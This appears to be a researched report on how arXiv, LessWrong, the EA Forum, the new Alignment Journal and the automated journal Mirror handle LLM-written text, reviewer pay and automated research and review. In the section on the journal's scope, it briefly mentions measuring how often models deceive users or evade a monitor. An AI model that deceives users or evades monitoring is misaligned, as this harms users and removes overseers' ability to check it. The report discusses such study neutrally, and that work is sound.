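If submissions had grown in October by the previous two years' average of about 825 a month, arXiv would have received about 41,200, slightly fewer than it did. But submissions had recently jumped, from about 30,000 a month between March and July to 40,363 in September. If they had kept rising at the July-to-September rate of about 5,000 a month, October would have brought about 45,400, and the cap might have prevented more than 3,000 of them. Both projections are crude, because some of September's jump may have come from the end of the summer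 holidays, and conference deadlines can shift papers from one month to another.

The total is also a poor measure of what arXiv wanted to achieve. The cap affects only people who would have submitted at least three papers in a month. If 500 of them sent two papers each instead of six, while 2,500 other people each sent one more than in September, the total would rise by 500 even though the cap had kept out 2,000 papers. Moderators might still be better off if those 2,000 were the papers that took up their time.

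Several months of data on the number of submitters, the rejection rate and the length of the queue would be more useful. The cap might look worse in that data than it did in October, since teams may need a month or two to start taking turns.

### LessWrong's labels

In 2025, LessWrong barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established users could use a model's help if they vouched for everything in the post and left out whatever they could not verify. They were also supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid typical AI-assistant style. They could include unedited AI text in a labelled collapsible section.

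Moderators could not see how long an author had spent on a post, but they could recognise the banned style. In March 2026, LessWrong admitted that the ban on this style had in practice become a ban on LLM writing. Moderators had enforced it mostly consistently against new users but "very inconsistently" against existing ones.

The new rule requires authors to put "LLM output" in a marked block that names the model. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. Authors do not have to label light edits, code, or facts and arguments that they found with a model's help but describe in their own words. Under the 2025 rule, an author could make a machine draft acceptable by working on it long enough, but the new rule requires a label however much work the author does.

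A detector scans the text outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. LessWrong extended this check to established users and lowered the threshold, which it did not publish. New users can also use the blocks, but moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly LLM output.

The moderators made the blocks inconspicuous, with little more than a different font and the model's name at the top, because they did not want to discourage authors from using them. Many readers couldn't see where a block ended. One reader nearly complained that a section by Claude in the announcement broke the new rule, then noticed that it was in a block.

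### Is LLM text testimony?

The moderators took much of their reasoning from *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay by the LessWrong user Tsvi. Tsvi starts from the premise that people read one another's words mainly to engage with the mind that produced them. In Tsvi's view, LLM text had no such mental life behind it as of 2025, so it could not serve the same purpose in a conversation. Tsvi concludes that people should not share LLM text as if somebody had written it, and that readers would be unwise to treat it that way.

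The claim about mental life is contentious, but the moderators do not rely on it. It is enough for them that the named author did not produce the text. They compare the problem to plagiarism, which misleads readers about what an author believes as well as taking credit from someone else. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the author may reread the sentence and find that they aren't confident. A model that only edits can cause the same problem by adding a qualifier or swapping a word. One moderator was more concerned that an author who posts a sentence vouches that it is interesting and belongs in the discussion, when it may be filler from a model.

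The testimony argument is strongest for posts that depend on the author's judgement. If an experienced researcher writes that a line of work seems unpromising, readers learn something from that researcher's opinion, but much less if a model supplied it. Reports of experiments also depend on the author's word that the experiments took place. A computer-checked proof doesn't depend on anyone's word, so the argument gives little reason to care who wrote it.

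Posts that state their authors' own beliefs can also be wrong. One reader suggested that authors should be able to defend each claim without an LLM's help, and cited a post about solar storms whose author had used LLMs for research. After the moderators selected the post for special attention, a commenter showed it to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, but still thought its main thesis was sound. The March rule would not have required a label on the post if the author had written the sentences.

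### Neel Nanda's dictated posts

The best-known objection came from Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher. Nanda often dictates a complete rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of earlier writing and instructions to preserve the author's voice, and then edits the result. The new rule, as worded, seemed to require labels on the full text of several of Nanda's widely read posts, including one that sets out a strategy for interpretability research. Nanda expected readers to take such a label to mean that the text was worthless machine output, and would have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

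Nanda suggested that authors choose a tag showing how much a model had contributed. A moderator replied that this would not preserve testimony, because LessWrong posts often mention experiences, such as being surprised by a result, and a reader of a post marked "50% AI-written" could not tell which of these a model had invented. Nanda then proposed that authors declare that they stood by a post as fully as if they had written it themselves. The moderator did not trust people to judge this correctly, because new users made such declarations about poor posts every day and even respected users got it wrong too often.

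However, the moderators relented on Nanda's own posts. They had not been thinking of dictation when they wrote the rule, and they considered it a different matter as long as the later editing was light. None of the four posts Nanda listed read like machine text to them, and all four scored zero on their detector. They also offered to check heavily edited posts before publication and exempt those whose authors stood behind every statement. Nanda proposed changing the rule to cover text "written or dictated by a human", and a moderator thought that was reasonable.

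The outcome was sensible, but it makes the rule harder to follow. An author can't tell from the wording whether a model's edits are "substantial", and the moderators explained the word by saying "We'll know it when we see it." In doubtful cases, the decision depends on the detector and the moderators' judgement of style. This favours authors who can get a model to write inconspicuously, whether or not they hold the opinions it expresses. But a mistake does much less harm on LessWrong than it did in the NeurIPS position paper track, because an author whose post is rejected can ask a moderator to look at it or put the text in a block.

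### The Alignment Forum and research by AI

The March announcement does not mention the Alignment Forum, but the same rule should apply to posts there, because the LessWrong team runs both sites and Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum restricts who can post directly, so its authors are mostly established users. The biggest change for them is the automatic check, which LessWrong previously applied in full only to newcomers.

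At about the same time, a LessWrong user and a moderator argued over how the rule would affect alignment research produced by AI systems. The user thought a good result should count regardless of who wrote it. Under the new rule, someone who had spent weeks guiding a coding agent through a study would have to do good research and then persuade people to read it despite the label. The user worried that the people best at directing AI research, who might not have a reputation on LessWrong, would take their work elsewhere. The user proposed alternatives such as a separate credit score for responsible LLM use, which authors would lose if they repeatedly posted rubbish.

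The moderator answered that the rule restricts writing, not research. Models had probably done much of the work behind a recent empirical study on LessWrong by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and the moderator called this "totally fine". But the moderator did not think models could yet produce useful alignment research by themselves, at least not so easily that having an expert check it and write it up would add significantly to the effort. LessWrong was also receiving a stream of poor machine-written posts, and the moderator urged the critic to look through the public list of rejections. The moderator expected that if models could do such research almost automatically, people would have to rethink far more than a forum's rules.

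The moderator's stronger argument is about volume. Suppose one in a hundred unlabelled machine-written posts contained a valuable result, and a reader needed ten minutes to recognise each of the others as worthless. Finding the good one would take nearly 17 hours. Few readers would persist, so the good result would go unread even if no rule excluded it. The moderator's claim about what models can do has held up less well since the exchange in early 2026. A filter based on the weakness of current models needs regular review.

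The critic replied with a rough count of only about a dozen manual rejections for LLM writing in six months, compared with 507 accepted posts in February 2026 alone. The count understates the problem because the automatic system made the great majority of the rejections. The critic was willing to let machine-written posts make up as much as a tenth of the site to find out whether any were good.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an author can publish an AI-written study in a block labelled as such. The remaining drawback is the stigma of the label, which matters most for unknown authors. They could reduce it by publishing their code and data, so that readers can test the result without trusting whoever described it.

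Since 2025, LessWrong has normally required an AI agent to have a human collaborator who vouches for its post. An agent may post alone if it has information that is not widely known and has good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. The March update kept this exception.

### The EA Forum's automatic labels

The EA Forum at first relied on authors to disclose LLM-written text at the top of a post. In July 2026, it replaced these disclosures with labels from Pangram because authors had been disclosing too much or too little (EA Forum, 2026). Some added a warning even when they had written everything themselves or had used a model only for research. Others posted low-effort machine text and stated that they had substantially edited it and endorsed the result.

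Careful authors thus made their posts look worse than they were. One reader thought that the forum's default warning box had frightened people into disclosing mere copy-editing. Careless authors made their posts look better than they were by giving false assurances, similar to those that LessWrong's moderators described to Nanda.

Pangram now scans every new post, and the site either leaves the post unlabelled or marks it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. They had been using Pangram privately to settle doubtful cases and found it "remarkably accurate", but they don't describe testing it on posts whose authorship they knew. An author who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post.

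Authors can also see the label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This lets them contest a mistaken label early, but it also lets them keep rewording a machine-written post until the label disappears.

The moderators describe their policy as liberal, between banning LLM text and leaving everything to votes. A ban would exclude writers who express themselves better with a model's help. Relying on votes alone would waste readers' time, because a machine-written post can look worthwhile until someone has read enough to see that its ideas would fit in a couple of bullet points. Labelled posts stay on the site, but moderators may move bad ones to the author's personal blog section, where fewer people will see them. The moderators have said they will reconsider the policy if low-effort posts multiply or valued authors lose interest in the forum.

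Readers disagreed about whether labels should be based on authorship. One wanted to know whether another person was speaking, and argued that votes can separate good arguments from bad ones but can't show who wrote them. Another was more worried about authors who accept a model's faulty research and describe it in their own words. Pangram wouldn't flag those posts, this reader argued, but it would flag a post whose author had checked every step of the reasoning and let the model write it up.

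In its examples, the forum recommends working an idea back and forth with a model until the essay is good, and discourages giving a model some bullet points and posting whatever comes back. Posts written either way could be labelled "Mostly AI-written".

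## Two new journals: the Alignment Journal and Mirror

The forums publish alignment research without certifying it, and the big conferences, which do certify it, have reviewers who are short of time. In October 2026 a group of alignment researchers opened the Alignment Journal. Its authors and reviewers may use LLMs as they like, and it relies on reviewers, whom it pays and names publicly, to judge the result. Another new journal, Mirror, publishes interpretability research that LLMs carried out and wrote up.

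### Nine papers in eight months

The Alignment Journal grew out of the proceedings of ILIAD, a 2024 conference on mathematical approaches to alignment that about 120 people attended. The first issue of the proceedings contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, which the organisers called "silly" in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025). They had randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so reviewers often judged work they knew little about.

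They still thought the field needed a journal, because every existing venue had a serious fault. In their plans for the Alignment Journal, they complain that traditional journals are slow and expensive and often lack expertise in the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences, in their view, favour short-term gains in performance over long-term understanding, and draw on a restricted pool of rushed, weakly motivated reviewers. Workshops filter submissions poorly and don't give authors a formal publication. Forum posts appear at once, but experts read few of them closely. The organisers also saw substantial truth in the academic view of alignment research as sloppy, prone to reinventing known results and reluctant to engage with its best critics.

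They chose a journal over a conference so that authors could submit at any time and editors could look for specialists in other disciplines. But unlike a conference, which can require its authors to review, a journal has to persuade people to review, which is one reason to pay them.

### Editors and a late start

Two managing editors, Jess Riedel of NTT Research and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency, run the Alignment Journal. Eight senior editors are responsible for scholarly decisions, according to the journal's account of its organisation. They include Vanessa Kosoy, who looks for provable guarantees of safe behaviour, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group at MIT. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to handle each paper, and the full board hears appeals.

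Charitable funds paid for the journal's first year. When a commenter asked about money from AI companies, Riedel thought the risk of bias outweighed the benefit, but would consider personal donations from their employees. The journal already has some ties to the companies. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor, also leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Tsimerman, one of seven advisers, works on AI safety at OpenAI. Advisers don't normally handle papers, though one who agrees to act as ombudsman may hear complaints against the editors.

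Riedel had hoped to receive the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal began inviting selected authors in September and opened to everyone on 22 October. At the time, its home page listed a paper under review on how to approve an AI agent's actions without asking a person about every step.

The journal does not seem to have published a paper by early December. This is unsurprising, because it had opened only six weeks earlier and its plans gave reviewers four weeks for a first report. Riedel eventually aims to publish papers about a month after submission, but warned that the journal would be slower at first. For now, readers can judge its methods only from its plans and one earlier trial.

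### Correctness, insight and value

A paper has to satisfy three criteria. The first is correctness, which covers proofs, methods and arguments, and how openly the authors state their caveats. A serious caveat belongs in the abstract. An experiment that others would struggle to reproduce counts as weaker evidence.

The second criterion, insight, requires a paper to advance the principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score alone is not enough. The paper does not have to be strictly new, so a synthesis of scattered results can qualify.

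The third criterion, value, requires a paper to be worth more to some alignment researchers than anything else they could currently read. If a paper is correct but only might be useful to someone one day, the editors send it to arXiv or to venues that judge only correctness. This helps filter out the many competent but pointless papers that LLMs can produce, which can pass every test for fabricated references. However, reviewers often disagree about value, and in a small field, a few editors could decide by their own tastes which research looks important.

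### What the reviewers thought

When a conference accepts a paper, its reviewers' doubts may be hard to find. ICLR publishes its reviews, but a reader has to work through a long argument to learn which objections were left unresolved. The Alignment Journal addresses this with a review summary, which it used to call a reviewer abstract. One reviewer of each accepted paper writes this short guide for potential readers, and the journal publishes it beside the authors' abstract.

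The organisers tried this at ODYSSEY, the 2025 edition of ILIAD. They asked reviewers for 150 to 500 words on a paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Reviewers who thought something was weak had to describe the fault, so that readers could make up their own minds.

The best published example concerns a paper by Abram Demski on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In the abstract, Demski offers a new approach to a problem whose existing solutions relied on strong assumptions. The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, warned that Demski's theorems also rely on strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. Herrmann still recommended the paper to people interested in the subject. Someone deciding whether to build on the theorems would learn more from Herrmann's comments than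 from knowing that the paper was accepted.

Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewers can't agree on it. Editors won't want to lose a paper they have already paid people to review, so authors have some power to soften the criticism. The organisers expected disputes at ODYSSEY and found very few, but they did not report how much reviewers changed their drafts to avoid disputes.

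Reviewers know who the authors are, but authors learn who reviewed their paper only if the journal accepts it. The journal then publishes the reviewers' names by default, though an editor can make an exception. Having their names attached to a paper gives reviewers a reason to be careful before they approve it. The organisers concede that this doesn't expose reviewers who reject papers unfairly. Under the plans, if a paper is rejected, its authors may publish their exchange with the reviewers, but the reviewers stay anonymous.

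### $600 or $1,500 for a review

The organisers expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. To make this concrete, they gave an example of a payment scheme. In dollars, it comes to

q(100 + 20n) + 100w + 300s,

where n is the number of pages without appendices and w the number of weeks by which the reviewer beats the four-week deadline. The multiplier q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for a standard one, and s is 1 if the reviewer also writes the summary and 0 otherwise.

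| Review | Base pay | For excellence | For speed | For the summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pages, standard, one week early | $500 | $0 | $100 | $0 | $600 |
| 20 pages, excellent, two weeks early, with summary | $500 | $500 | $200 | $300 | $1,500 |
| 10 pages, excellent, on time | $300 | $300 | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| 10 pages, standard, three weeks early | $300 | $0 | $300 | $0 | $600 |

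The first two rows are the organisers' own examples. The last two show that a reviewer of a ten-page paper earns as much for an ordinary report after one week as for an excellent one after four. For shorter papers, the quick ordinary report pays more. The scheme therefore rewards thoroughness mainly on long papers, where it matters most for checking proofs, but a short paper can also contain a difficult proof.

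Speed payments are also risky at a journal that lets reviewers use LLMs. A reviewer could have a model write a passable report on a 20-page paper in minutes, submit it three weeks early and collect $800. Only an editor who notices that the report is poor can prevent this.

The $300 payment for the summary gives a reviewer who hopes to write one a small financial reason to recommend acceptance, because only accepted papers get a summary. The journal could remove this incentive by paying for a summary of every reviewed paper and publishing only the summaries of accepted papers.

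The organisers list several risks. Payment can drive out goodwill, as in an Israeli study in which parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres began to fine them. Editors may be generous to their friends, and reviewers may dispute an editor's opinion of their work. Some of the best-qualified people can't take the money, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories, and foreign students on some visas. The journal plans to let them donate it to charity, which the organisers admit is a much weaker incentive.

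They consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, and review would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost. That seems cheap if review uncovers a mistake that other researchers would have built on. But reviewing a hundred papers a year would cost $300,000, and the journal intends not to charge authors, so it will depend on donors for as long as it pays reviewers.

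At its launch, the journal confirmed that it pays reviewers and gives them a bonus for submitting early. It had called the scheme above a starting point and said it would change or abandon payment if the effects were bad.

### What the ODYSSEY trial measured

ODYSSEY offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, another $200 for an excellent one, and $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. Each paper had about 2.5 reviews at an average of $300, for a total of roughly $850 per paper including the abstract. If every review was at least useful, that average implies editors rated about half of them excellent. The organisers had originally reserved the higher payment for "unusually excellent" reviews.

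First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors afterwards. This might mean that the journal should pay reviewers for the whole exchange with authors. But the conference's deadlines also encouraged prompt first reports, and the organisers could not separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of payment.

When the organizers described the trial, they had not yet paid anyone or surveyed the participants. They report no comparison with unpaid reviewers and no test of whether paid reviewers found more errors. The trial had no speed bonus and no payment by length, so it provides little evidence about those parts of the new scheme. The trial showed that reviewers would write abstracts of this kind and that authors would usually accept them.

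The journal itself could run a better test. Editors could offer the speed bonus on a random half of papers, then have someone rate the quality of each review without knowing whether the bonus was offered. With a few dozen papers a year, they could detect whether the bonus encourages careless reviews only if the effect were large.

### LLMs for everyone

The Alignment Journal's AI policy, set out in its post on adapting to AI, is far more permissive than the rules at ICML or on LessWrong. Authors, reviewers and editors may use LLMs for anything. They are responsible for whatever they write as a product of their own judgement, and passing on a model's mistake is "as serious as repeating a false claim heard offhand from a colleague". Reviewers must also tick a box to disclose how they used AI. The other people in the discussion can see this disclosure, but the plan does not include showing it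 to readers of the published summary.

The organisers argue against banning reviewers' use of LLMs because they think a ban would be impossible to enforce and that alignment researchers already rely heavily on these tools. If LLMs cause harm at a venue designed before they existed, the organisers would rather change the incentives than restrict the tools. They expect reputation, trust and a reviewer's record to discourage laziness better than a rule against it would.

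The Alignment Journal requires every submission to be on a public preprint server already, with its authors' names. A common objection to LLM use in reviewing, which ICML shared, is that reviewers might upload unpublished manuscripts to commercial services, and it has little force here. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the server won't take, which should help people who write position papers now that arXiv's computer science section no longer accepts them without peer review.

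Editors will probably see the output of an AI-text detector when they decide whether to send a paper out for review, but they won't reject a paper because of it. The organisers believe that easily identifiable, mostly machine-written text is strongly correlated with low quality for now, so a high score is a reason to look more closely. They expect the correlation to reverse once AI writing becomes too good for people to imitate. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop used Pangram similarly.

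They are also building a tool that looks for mistakes an editor can confirm by reading a quoted paragraph or two, such as a faulty calculation or an unreliable inference. If the tool proves accurate, the journal may let it return a paper before an editor has seen it. Authors could resubmit after stating that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problem, so a false alarm would only delay an honest author.

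The organisers are more cautious about software that checks whether a source supports the sentence citing it. They are reluctant to spend time adding a separate tool when a general AI review service may soon include the same check. In a later note, the Alignment Journal warned that one such product, Manusights, reads only the abstract of the cited paper, so it could easily miss a caveat in the body of the paper.

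The journal expects to show reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, at a cost of about $30, after they have filed their own. The delay should keep reviewers from all focusing on the same faults, and AAAI plans something similar for 2027. The delay will help less when reviewers have already consulted a chatbot, because the service's report might repeat the chatbot's mistakes and appear to confirm them. The organisers knew of no systematic, independent comparison of these services with one another or with human reviewers, and most of the evidence they found was anecdotal.

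One reader of the plans wanted a filter for low-quality AI content from the start, arguing that such papers are becoming easier to write and harder to recognise, and that the journal would need time to perfect it. Riedel replied that editors could reject bad papers by hand for now, and that the open question was how soon they would need automated help. In another discussion, Riedel pointed to *Quantum*, a ten-year-old physics journal that charges modest fees, waives them for almost anyone who asks, and does not seem to have been overrun.

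That comparison is only partly reassuring, since quantum physics may attract fewer machine-written papers than AI does. If the Alignment Journal received as many submissions as the interpretability workshop did in 2026, and an editor spent 15 minutes on each, the first screening alone would take about 200 hours. The plan was to pay reviewers but not editors. The journal has one protection that workshops lack. A paper it publishes can't also appear at a conference, so authors who mainly want another line on a CV may prefer a more famous venue.

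### Claims the journal will not certify

The scope is much narrower than the name suggests. A submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem or an argument "precise enough to be wrong" can meet this standard. The editors welcome experiments that test such a claim, and they want more negative results, including counterexamples and refutations of published work. The final scope includes moral philosophy, although Riedel had worried that publishing philosophy might make a new mathematical journal look less rigorous.

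Editors will normally decline benchmarks, datasets, attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and tests of a model's abilities or tendencies that offer no conceptual advance. They will also decline interpretability papers that report findings about a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish".

If a team found a circuit in one model that seemed to control whether it refuses dangerous requests, the journal would probably reject a paper that only described the circuit. It might accept one that worked out when finding such a circuit is good evidence that it causes the refusals. Researchers can't answer that question by rerunning an experiment's code, so the journal could be useful to interpretability researchers even if it publishes few of their experiments.

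The boundary will be hard to apply because the editors also invite "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", and such a study may depend on a model that its developer replaces within months. The editors will have to decide whether the findings will still be useful once the model is replaced. Governance and practical security are mostly outside the scope for now.

The organisers had a reason for leaving some of this out. When a reader asked about the scope of the ILIAD proceedings, they said they generally avoided subjects that already had good journals, such as almost all interpretability. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it deceives its users or evades a monitor. A paper that only measured this, however carefully, would fall outside the journal's scope. Anthropic's claim that its current models pose a low risk would fit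 equally poorly, so outside evaluators such as METR will still have to check such claims.

The journal encourages authors to share code and data but does not require it, even for the experiments it accepts. If something needed to reproduce the work is missing, the review summary should include a warning. Reviewers and editors must consider how easily others could reproduce the work, but nobody has to rerun an experiment. Riedel also thinks compulsory preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results, is too cumbersome for exploratory work. An author could therefore run ten versions of an experiment and report only the one that worked, and a reviewer who had just the paper would have little chance of noticing.

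### Mirror

Mirror welcomes many of the interpretability studies that the Alignment Journal would decline. The Machine Institute, which runs Mirror, calls it a fully automated journal. According to the description reproduced in The Living Library's *Mirror*, LLMs conduct all the research, which is about LLMs, and write all the papers. Much of the research is mechanistic interpretability, but the journal accepts any rigorous work that improves understanding of LLMs.

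The Machine Institute argues that companies are already automating research that makes AI more capable, and that interpretability will fall behind unless it is automated too. The institute hopes for important discoveries but also wants many small and confirmatory results. People don't have time to read thousands of minor results, but an AI system might learn something from all of them. The institute expects the papers to become training data for future systems that do safety research.

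An automated journal has some merit. Conferences reward novelty, so researchers have little reason to test whether a circuit found in one model also exists in five others. An automated journal could publish such tests cheaply. Because it states that LLMs wrote everything, nobody needs a detector to identify LLM-written papers.

The description does not explain who or what decides that a paper is rigorous. It mentions no human or AI reviewers, no reruns of experiments and no procedure for corrections, so readers can't assume that a person has checked any particular paper. The Alignment Journal's organisers came across Mirror after publishing their own AI plans, and asked whether anyone found it useful.

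The *AutoInterp Agent Framework*, a publicly available program for the same kind of research, gives an idea of what automated checking can involve. Its documentation does not mention Mirror, so the two may be unrelated. The program takes a topic, or finds one by reading three papers from a collection of several hundred, and chooses a research question. An agent such as Claude then plans the analysis, writes and runs the code, and judges whether the results answer the question. By default it can go through six rounds before it draws the figures and writes the report. The whole process takes about two hours.

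The next step is an automated peer review called AutoCritique. An agent reads the report, the analyses and the figures, and returns a verdict of accept, reject, or revise and resubmit. If it requests revisions, it writes a separate file for each problem, which the research agent can use in another round. AutoCritique has more evidence than most human reviewers because it can compare the report with the files behind it. But the documentation describes it as reading the analyses, whereas MechEvalAgent repeats them.

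After a rejection, the program adds "REJECT" to the name of the project's folder but still assembles the code and a notebook as it would for any other study. If the review agent can't run, the program skips the review. A person can comment after each major stage, but that option is off by default.

Checking such studies by hand would take at least as long as producing them. Bai and colleagues' human judges took an average of 2.2 hours to apply the checklist to each project, and one copy of AutoInterp running day and night could complete more than 4,000 studies a year. Undetected errors could enter the training data of the systems that the Machine Institute wants to help, much as authors have copied references to nonexistent papers from Google Scholar.

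An automated journal could still show readers how far to trust it by having people check a random sample of its papers. Checking 50 would take about 110 hours at the pace of Bai and colleagues' judges. If the checkers found no serious errors, the share of all the journal's papers with such errors would probably be below 6%. If they found serious errors in 20, readers would know to treat each paper as a lead to follow up.
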